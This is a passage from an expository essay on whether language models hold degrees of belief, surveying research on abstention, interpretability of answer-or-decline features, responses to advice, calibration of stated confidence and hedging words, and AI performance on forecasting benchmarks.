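In the original experiments, Gemma 3's activations just before it chose an option separated questions it would get right from those it would get wrong with an AUROC of only 0.59. Any information about correctness that the activations added to the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention. Something else in the activations did predict abstention, with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers accounted for both measures, but they do not know what it is.

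A readiness to commit could still be a credence, since people can be sure of things for bad reasons, but it would have to represent the answer as likely to be right. A habit of answering boldly on some topics and timidly on others would also predict commitment, but it should not combine with a stated threshold the way a probability does. The fourth phase therefore counts against explaining commitment by boldness alone, though stated confidence added almost nothing for DeepSeek in that phase.

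### Familiar names

Whether a model answers may also depend on something simpler than an estimate of probability. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a mechanism in its model Claude. The full study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how some features switch others on or off.

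"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude declines to answer questions by default. One group of features is active for any question and leads Claude to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When the question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities becomes active and suppresses this default, so Claude answers. Claude still declines a question about "Michael Batkin", a name it doesn't recognize, because nothing suppresses the default.

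The researchers confirmed this by intervening. When they activated the features for a known answer, or suppressed those for an unknown name, Claude quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess. Claude can also make up an answer without intervention when a name is familiar but it has no other information about the person, because the known-answer feature then suppresses the default reply. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

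This signal clearly affects what the model does, but it reflects familiarity with a name, not a degree of belief in any particular answer. Someone who has heard of Michael Jordan may have no idea who taught him chemistry. Familiarity can still be a useful cue to whether one knows the answer, and people probably rely on it too.

Familiarity with the subject of the question probably can't explain the results of the abstention experiments. In Gemma 3, activations at the end of the question, before the answer options, contained almost no information about either measure of confidence. That information appeared only after the model had processed the options. The model could still have been reacting to how familiar the *options* were, as a pupil might choose Linus Pauling because his is the only name she recognizes.

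### Changing an answer

A belief should also affect whether someone sticks to an answer when given the chance to revise it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B changed 97% of the wrong answers it had just rejected, but only 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. About a third of the new answers were right in either case. The contrast is partly due to the conversation, because Gemma's verdict was already in the text and it would be odd to repeat an answer straight after calling it wrong. The verdict is better evidence that Gemma uses its confidence, since the patching experiments showed that the confidence signal stored after the answer can drive the verdict, even if Gemma doesn't need that signal when the answer is intact.

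Advice from someone else gives a more exact test, because Bayes' rule specifies how much it should change the model's confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for each city. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. They had invented the other model, so they could set its accuracy and whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. They also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".

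If Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3 + 0.2\times 0.7} = 0.63$$

and it should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The table compares this rule with what Gemma did when its first answer was hidden.

| Accuracy of the adviser who disagreed | Confidence above which Gemma should keep its answer | Confidence above which it usually did |
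|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma's confidence sharply affected its decision. It almost always switched answers when its confidence was below a certain level, and rarely when it was above. But that level was much too high. An adviser who is right half the time on questions with two options provides no information, yet Gemma usually switched when such an adviser disagreed, unless its confidence was at least 77%. Averaged over all levels of adviser accuracy, disagreement changed Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule allows, while agreement changed it about 10% more than the rule allows.

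Gemma changed its answer less often when it could see its first answer. Across all kinds of advice, it switched 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Its confidence in the answer was also about 21 points higher when the answer was visible, though seeing it again gave Gemma no new evidence about where a city is.

In a further experiment, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when they had replaced it and 8.8% of the time when they had not, so it was not just copying. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering, were also more likely to keep an answer they could see. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same kind of bias in stated confidence, and reduced it by presenting the model's answer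 as the user's.

Kumaran and colleagues therefore have good evidence that models act on something like confidence when they reconsider an answer. But that confidence depends heavily on who seems to have given the answer and whether anyone objects, even though neither has much to do with a city's latitude, which is what the models were asked about.

### Bets and stakes

One can also build a threshold into a bet, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and deducts $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. If a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected gain from giving it is

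$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A model that uses its credences well should therefore answer more selectively as the penalty rises.

*BAS* (2026) turns this into a score by averaging the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A model that states a confidence of $s$ when its real chance of being right is $p$ has an expected score of

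$$s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$$

which is highest when $s$ equals $p$. With a real chance of 70%, stating 70% earns 0.34 and stating 50% earns 0.29, while stating 99% loses 0.39. The score is therefore much harder on overconfidence than on excessive caution.

However, the score comes from applying the threshold to the model's stated confidence, so the model never has to choose whether to answer. The score measures whether the confidence would be a good basis for decisions, not whether the model uses it. A model can fail to act on its stated confidence, as when small Qwen models in Ghosh and colleagues' study declined to answer many questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90% or more, although answering was worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

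Larger stakes add another complication, because people often accept less than a gamble's average return to avoid the risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered six models gambles with average returns between $10 and $10 million. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick valued the gambles within 4% of their average return at every size. The other four models, which are more capable, became more cautious as the sums grew. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, for example, valued the smallest gambles about 5% below their average return and the largest about 15% below. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the models may be reproducing how people write about large sums.

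These gambles did not depend on whether the model's own answers were right, so they don't test its confidence directly. But they do show why a bet can mismeasure credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in rain and is equally cautious when betting on the weather. It would pay 66.5% of the prize for a small bet on rain but only 59.5% for a very large one. Anyone who took the price as the model's credence would conclude that it had become less sure of rain, when only the size of the bet had changed.

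## Do words such as "probably" match the model's confidence?

A chatbot that calls rain in Manchester "likely" can mislead its readers in two ways. It may attach a different probability to the word than they do, for example by using "likely" to mean "almost certain". Or it may define "likely" as they do but write it whether its own confidence in rain is 95% or 40%. Only the second fault, a failure to report its confidence, bears directly on degrees of belief, since a dictionary can define "likely" correctly without having any degrees of belief.

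### What models take "likely" to mean

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024, since published in *npj Complexity*) compared the probabilities that five models and people assigned to 17 phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama 2 models and ERNIE-4.0, which the Chinese company Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text. The researchers gave the models sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked how probable it was that "they" would launch first. The human figures came from 123 people, mostly undergraduates, who answered the University of Illinois' 2019 internet survey *Perception of Probability Words*.

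GPT-4's median answer matched the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". It differed by 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely" and by 15 for "likely". In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's on 12 of the 17 phrases and GPT-3.5's on 11. Ballon reports 13 of 17 for the published version in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article from the researchers' institute.

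The study became known for the claim that chatbots mean 80% when they say "likely" while people take it to mean 65%. These numbers were in the headline of an article by one of the researchers, but Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives them as an example of what a model "might" mean. The 15-point gap was measured for GPT-4. The 80% and 65% figures are less certain, since Cohen (2023), in *For probabilities, use Fermi numbers, not words*, puts the human median at 70%. The headline also confuses the two faults, because Tang and colleagues measured what probability GPT-4 attaches to "likely" when it reads the word, not how confident GPT-4 is when it writes it.

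The researchers also tried sentences about "he" or "she", such as "She probably takes the bus to work". The GPT models' answers varied less across these sentences, and for several phrases they were always the same. The study found no clear difference between the two pronouns, although Kejriwal's article describes the reduced variation as an effect of changing "he" to "she". The pronouns may not be the cause of it, since the sentences that contained them were all about everyday habits, while the neutral ones ranged from film festivals to military airfields.

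Asking in Chinese made little difference for most phrases. The GPT models' medians moved by 10 points for "highly likely", but by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5 for "we doubt". Translation may explain the largest shifts, because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect".

### Newer models

A model's answer to such questions may also depend on whether it judges the statement true. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites earlier work in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when it came with a statement they judged true. This effect was much larger in models than in people. GPT-4's figures may therefore partly reflect its own views about film festivals. To avoid this, Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, eleven words or phrases on their own. They compared the answers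 with averages from 20 older studies of people.

On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and gave almost the same probabilities as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged 51% for models and 37% for people. Some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero, and others a chance near 50%.

Apart from the three fixed points, the models gave words higher numbers than people do. The gap was about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones. Petridis and colleagues call this difference only suggestive, because it was at the edge of statistical significance and disappeared when they asked the models to explain their answers. Because of the general bias, a patient who reads in a model's answer that side effects are "unlikely" will probably imagine a smaller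 risk than the model associates with the word.

In one respect the models were tidier than people. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their numbers would add up to 100.

| Pair | Sum for models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|
| impossible, certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| very unlikely, very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| unlikely, likely | 95.7 | 85 |
| improbable, probable | 91.3 | 84 |

The researchers also tested translation from numbers to words and back. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. If 72 became "likely" and "likely" became 75, the error was 3 points. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25, and four of the smaller models did worse. The researchers could not distinguish the results for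 one of these, Mistral 7B, from chance.

Some models misinterpreted the task when they were asked to explain their answers. GPT-OSS-20B once gave 1% for "almost certain" because it had estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text. One would expect this mistake from a system that only predicts words, but it was rare, and the strongest models did not make it.

Tang and colleagues set GPT-4 a harder task, in which it had to work out the chance before choosing a word. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and GPT-4 had to choose whether the next would be "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" below 99. On the researchers' scale, the right choice for a 60% chance was "maybe". GPT-4 did much better than random guessing but was far from consistent, often keeping the same word when the chance changed.

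### Whether the words follow the model's own confidence

A model can translate perfectly between words such as "probably" and numerical probabilities and still choose its hedges by habit. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that stated confidence is just more text, because training teaches a model how people express certainty but not how often those people are right. *Position* (2026) instead treats stated confidence as an accurate or inaccurate description of the model's own expected performance. If the first view is right, a model's stated confidence should be only weakly related to its other signs of confidence.

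In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. The models chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Across questions, the correlation between this rating and the probability the model had given the chosen option averaged only 0.135.

Averaging each model's results on each task before computing the correlation raised it to 0.48, but this figure is misleading because post-trained models had both higher ratings and higher probabilities than base models, which is enough to produce a correlation. Among the post-trained models alone, the correlation was zero.

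Ratings and probabilities can be related even if their correlation is low, because two numbers that barely vary can't show much of a pattern together. Many models rated nearly every answer 8, 9 or 10, and many post-trained models also assigned nearly every chosen option a probability close to 1. Zhang and colleagues did find higher correlations where the ratings were more spread out. They describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, meaning that it transmits only some of the information about the model's probabilities.

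A model's stated confidence can carry useful information. When GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, a simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised accuracy to 78.3%.

But text that has no bearing on the answer also affected the ratings. Putting criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the question raised the ratings and made them follow the probabilities less closely. Telling models to base their ratings on their output probabilities made no significant difference. Praise can also raise a person's confidence, but it would be odd if criticism did too.

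### A private dialect of hedging

Models may use hedging words consistently but in their own way. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, people would misread it, but anyone who studied its usage could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistent usage in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, using at most one hedging phrase per sentence. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of its other sampled answers that did not contradict that sentence. They then averaged this measure over all the sentences containing "perhaps" to find the confidence that the model expressed with that word.

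For GPT-5, these averages missed the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.11 when the questions came from the same set and by 0.26 when they came from a different one, so a reader who had learned what its "perhaps" meant on one subject would often misjudge it on another. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, 0.08 and 0.12, but mainly because its phrases all had nearly the same average. This made its confidence easy to predict, but a reader could learn very little about it from which phrase the model used.

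Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left that out, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though it held steady for one small Qwen model. The models apparently distinguish hedging from not hedging much better than they distinguish one hedge from another. If so, a reader could learn from "likely" that the chatbot is unsure about rain, but not how unsure.

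Agreement among samples is an imperfect measure of confidence, and people also use "probably" differently on different subjects. Still, this test is fairer than comparing models with human dictionaries, and the models mostly failed it. Models do better with numbers in some settings. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, the strongest models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well. But those models were judging cases from a description rather than rating their own answers, and most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested were much weaker.

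### Why stated confidence is too high

One proposed explanation is that a model's representation of how likely it is to be right is unrelated to its representation of how confident it will say it is. Miao and Ungar's *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* tested this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked each question 50 times to find how often the model got it right, and trained a probe to predict this from activations before the model started to answer. They trained a second probe to predict the model's stated confidence, using activations from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating. In Qwen2.5 7B, both probes worked, but their directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.04 at every layer.

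Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for an honest rating but does not use it. The perpendicular probe directions alone are weak evidence for this, because accuracy and stated confidence could still rise and fall together across questions. Similarly, a chart of people's heights and weights has perpendicular axes, yet taller people tend to be heavier.

For each question, the researchers used the first probe to estimate the model's chance of being right, then steered its activations until its average rating matched that estimate. On mathematics problems, the expected calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral. The activations therefore contained much better information about the model's accuracy than its ratings did. As with any probe, though, the model itself may not have been able to use that information.

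They also report that asking for a rating and a solution in the same prompt makes the two directions point in opposite ways, with a similarity as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. At most, the *instruction* to solve the problem could have had this effect.

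A second explanation is that particular parts of the network raise stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts in two post-trained models with 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers that had high ratings with the right answers, and kept the cases where this made high ratings less likely relative to low ones. They then traced which connections in the network accounted for this difference.

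A small circuit produced most of the preference for high ratings. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74 to 79% of that preference. Largely the same components were involved on all three sets of questions. The researchers then weakened the contribution of the ten most important components while the models gave their ratings. On one set, this cut the calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. The improvement was much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

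Because of how the researchers selected cases, some of what they call inflation may be ordinary confidence in a false belief. Someone who sincerely believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will also become less confident if you replace her answer with "Canberra". However, the researchers report from further tests that the circuit responds to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is right. This fits a general push towards high numbers better than a set of separate misconceptions.

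A low calibration error also doesn't mean that the ratings had become good at picking out wrong answers. In Llama, the setting with the lowest calibration error, 0.018, had an average squared difference of 0.161 between confidence and outcome (counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0). A milder setting had a higher calibration error, 0.063, but a smaller squared difference, 0.146. The stronger intervention probably moved ratings towards the overall success rate, so that they differed less from one answer to another.

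### Training models to state uncertainty

If a model has the information but reports it badly, training should be able to improve the report without changing much else. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to state a confidence score after its answer. The reward depended on both the score and whether the answer was right. They compared this training with simpler methods on five sets of factual questions.

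| Method | Answers exactly right | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Rescaling all scores with one temperature | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of suitable scores | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

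A model that is usually wrong could achieve much of this by always stating a low number, but the trained model's scores must also have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. In a separate evaluation, the model got 35.8% of the answers right, and its scores had an average squared error of 0.166. Always stating 35.8% would have given an error of 0.230.

Guo and colleagues then compared the network before and after training. Its word probabilities had changed mainly at the digit of the confidence score and hardly at all during the reasoning. At that digit, the overall arrangement of the activations had barely changed in any layer. The clearest change was in the late layers, which had favoured high digits for right and wrong answers alike but, after training, shifted towards low digits for many wrong answers.

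Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of questions. This training changed the activations in the late layers much more than the confidence training did. They conclude that the confidence training sharpened a structure the model already had, while the marker required a new internal state.

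The first half of that conclusion is plausible, since it would be surprising if a model acquired a new sense of its own reliability with so little change to its activations. But a measure of the activations' overall arrangement can miss a small change that matters, so this is not proof. The results fit less well with the idea that stated confidence can only reflect how people talk. A model trained only on text may well start out that way, but feedback on its own answers can change what its stated confidence depends on. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* objects that such calibration comes from outside the model, but much of a weather forecaster's calibration also comes from outside, because she learns how good her forecasts are by seeing whether it rains.

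### No belief, or a bad report of one?

A mismatch between a model's words and its other signs of confidence could mean that the model has no degree of belief to report, or that it has one and reports it badly. The steering and training results favour the second explanation, at least for questions about whether the model's own answer is right, because they show that the model contains information about whether it is right before anyone corrects its ratings. This doesn't establish that the information was already a belief, since a belief also has to influence what the model does.

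A third possibility is that the words accurately report something else, such as how ready the model is to commit to its answer. In Kumaran's experiments on abstention, stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If "90%" expresses this readiness, comparing it with token probabilities or accuracy will make it look like a worse report than it is, though the chatbot's "likely" would still be no more useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

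People also report their confidence poorly. They are often overconfident about hard questions, and they disagree about what words such as "probably" mean. More than 5,000 people took Adam Kucharski's online quiz about 19 such phrases, and the probabilities they gave for the same phrase varied widely. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that they split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more probable. More than half of their estimates were multiples of 10, and one person in five gave only round numbers.

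People disagree about what "likely" means, but their behaviour provides separate evidence that they have degrees of belief. For models, the corresponding evidence comes from their choices, such as declining to answer or following a threshold, and it is stronger than the evidence from their words. A person may also use "likely" consistently across subjects, even if others use it differently, and most models failed to do this. Liu and Cohan did not give people the same test, so it is unclear how much better people would do.

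## Are the models' probabilities about the world or about text?

The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, but suppose that 60% of the people who write about the question say that it is, and the rest say that it isn't. A perfect predictor of text would give "visible" a probability of 0.6 as the next word, because that value has the lowest log loss. The probability would still be 0.6 if the wall were visible and people wrote the same things. So 0.6 is exactly right as an estimate of how people write about the wall, but far too high as a degree of belief that the wall is visible.

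Trivia and exam questions can't separate these two readings, because their usual answers are nearly always true.

### When text frequencies match the truth

Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days, and someone reports the weather accurately every day. Then 30% of the reports mention rain, and a model that learns this frequency has also learned the chance of rain. But suppose people write about the weather on 80% of rainy days and only 20% of dry ones. Rain then appears in 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, of the reports, although every report is true. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) cite a similar real case in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom say that a banana is yellow.

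If a question has a fixed answer, the share of writers who give a particular answer is a frequency, not a degree of belief. How strongly a reader should believe that answer depends on how the writers came to disagree.

| How 100 writers came to split 60 to 40 | Reasonable credence in the majority's claim |
|---|---|
| Each checked independently, and each had a 60% chance of being right | 0.9997 |
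| The 60 copied one source, the 40 copied another, and the sources are equally reliable | 0.5 |
| The 60 repeated a rumour, and the 40 had checked it carefully | near 0 |

In the first row, each writer in the majority multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each writer in the minority divides them by 1.5. The majority has 20 more writers than the minority, so even odds become about 3,300 to 1.

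A model's predictions can benefit from tracking more than how often a claim appears overall. Astronomers seldom claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, while lists of fun facts often do, and a model has to predict both. It might do so by representing what is true separately from who believes it, but representing what astronomers write would work almost as well. The difference would matter only where the experts are wrong too and the training text contains evidence against them. An experimenter could train a network on text from an invented world in which every author repeats a falsehood and scattered measurements contradict it, then test whether the network's answers match the falsehood or the measurements.

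### Three targets for one probability

Wagner and Abend, computer scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that researchers often expect one output probability to serve several incompatible purposes. Their 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML uses the example of a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, but people who write about coin tosses mention heads 80% of the time, the best probability for the word "heads" depends on the task.

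| Task | Best probability for "heads" |
|---|---|
| Continue a text as people would write it | 0.8 |
| Guess the result of one toss and be right as often as possible | 1 |
| Match the chance of heads | 0.7 |

Pretraining favours the value in the first row, and post-training that rewards correct answers favours the value in the second. Wagner and Abend call the first task estimating a distribution and the second predicting a response. Someone who wants to know the chance of heads needs the value in the third row, which neither kind of training is designed to produce.

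They therefore think it is a category error when researchers call post-trained models overconfident because of their output probabilities, since "the two distributions were never supposed to coincide". Suppose two models are asked when somebody was born. One gives a date, and the other gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If that date is the best guess available, both models should give it every time, however doubtful it is.

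The same confusion arises with opinions. In a 2022 survey that Wagner and Abend cite, about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced the survey's percentages would tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat, without any sign of doubt.

Wagner and Abend advise asking the model to state the probability in its answer, which they call second-order prediction. A system designed for accuracy gains nothing by exaggerating a probability when that probability is the answer. The preprint allows an exception for developers who train a separate probability estimator, but the conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls stated probabilities "the only theoretically sound method". Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and that listing them becomes impractical for long outputs such as stories. They think better models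 could overcome these faults, whereas correcting a bias towards the word "heads" would require changing the training data or the penalty.

The probability that a statement appears in text is different from the probability that it is true, but this doesn't show that output probabilities are useless as estimates of the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues' results for base models show that the two probabilities can agree in practice.

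The advice also doesn't remove the original problem, since a stated percentage is text too. If 60% of the people who estimate some risk write "90%", a perfect predictor of text will write "90%" 60% of the time, whether or not that estimate is accurate. Asking for a probability changes the question, but the answer will depend on the facts only if the model's training or reasoning makes it.

### What could make a probability about rain

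A number inside a model can be a degree of belief that it will rain only if something connects the number to rain. Philosophers disagree about what this connection, called grounding, consists of.

One family of theories starts from information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire because fire is more probable where there is smoke. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models' activations carry information about the world in the same way. They describe a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%, although the network had never received a picture or description of the board.

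In Othello, a list of moves fully determines the board, so the text can't misdescribe the world. An internal state of a model that tracks how many people say the Great Wall is visible from space carries information about those people, and also about the wall if people are usually right. The information a state carries therefore doesn't determine whether it is about the people or the wall.

Mandelkern and Linzen suggest instead that a model's words may get their reference from the community of speakers. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, people who believe only false things about the mathematician Peano still have beliefs about him, because their use of his name traces back through other speakers to him. If a language model inherits reference in this way, its word "Manchester" refers to the city. A defender of the parrot view can reply that joining a community of speakers requires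 an intention to use words as the others do, and that a model has no such intention. Inherited reference also wouldn't be enough to give the model a credence, since a machine that printed weather forecasts at random could inherit the meaning of "rain" without having any credence about rain.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. On this theory, a model's state could be a degree of belief in rain if it rose with reports of dark clouds, lowered the probability of a dry day and raised that of wet streets. Tests of coherence would then also test what a model's probabilities are about, and models would do much better on them within one conversation than across several. On the parrot view, these are still relations among words. Someone who memorized a dictionary in an unknown language would learn how its words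 relate to each other, but not which of them means "rain".

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that what a state is about depends on its function. A state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training preserved the state for that reason. They argue that post-training on human preferences can give states such a function, and that pretraining may do so in limited domains. Hofweber and colleagues hold instead that every state in a base model functions only to predict text. Othello is plausibly such a limited domain, because tracking the board made the Othello network's predictions good. The Great Wall is a harder case, since the wall affects the training penalty only through what people write about it.

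A defender of the parrot view can reply that if most human raters think the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, training on their ratings will favour that answer. This reply doesn't work if the reward depends on what happens rather than on what anyone believes. Researchers can use forecasting questions to train models with such rewards, and to test models trained without them.

### Forecasts of events that haven't happened

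Nobody can copy the result of next month's election from last year's text. Researchers therefore ask models for the probabilities of future events, wait, and score the answers. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score,

$$(f-o)^2$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Like the log loss, the Brier score is proper. If the real chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 90% expects 0.25.

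The best-known test is *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The research group Epoch AI points out that models can't have seen the answers in training, because the outcomes aren't known yet.

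The gap between models and superforecasters has closed quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better), and that models had already overtaken the general public. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

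The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports how a team of the best bots scored against a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
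| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, for the first time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that its entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and that its questions cover only about four months.

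The leading forecasting systems combine several language models, search for news and sometimes run calculations. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks that models lack the sense people get from experience of how things tend to go, but can make up for it by working out base rates from far more data. If he is right, a system can forecast events well without the experience that the octopus on the telegraph cable lacked.

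### Copying the crowd

Even when an event hasn't happened yet, a model can copy other people's forecasts of it. ForecastBench includes the market price in the prompt for every market question, and that price is roughly the crowd's probability. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated the score for submitting the price unchanged. Scores are on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50.

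| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who submits the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |

The baseline models lacked the research tools that tournament entrants may use, so they had little recent information apart from the market price. They would still have done better if they had repeated the price instead of adjusting it. Of 527 forecasters with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters showed signs of beating it, and neither result remains significant after correcting for the number of forecasters tested.

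Copying a price doesn't show that a model has no credence. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. But a good score that depends on the price is weak evidence that the model can estimate the chance of an event itself. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that a system anchored to the market moves whenever the market does, even when the market overreacts. (Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters.)

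The questions generated from databases are better evidence, because there is no market forecast to copy. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026. Betting also provides some evidence, since nobody can expect to profit by agreeing with the market. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 in about three months by betting where its AI disagreed with market prices. That is a short record, and companies with losses have less reason to publicize them.

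AI forecasters also share at least one large error with people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of that year. The systems may have absorbed a common misjudgment from text, or people and models may both rely on base rates, which work badly when a field changes this fast. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need questions on which the available evidence and published opinion point to different answers.

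Good forecasts show that models can do more than repeat answers they have read. They don't show whether a model is estimating the event or what newspapers will report about it, because the people scoring the forecasts usually learn the outcome from those reports. But people who follow a distant election also rely on newspapers, and we don't conclude that their opinions are only about newspapers.

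### Rewarding accurate confidence

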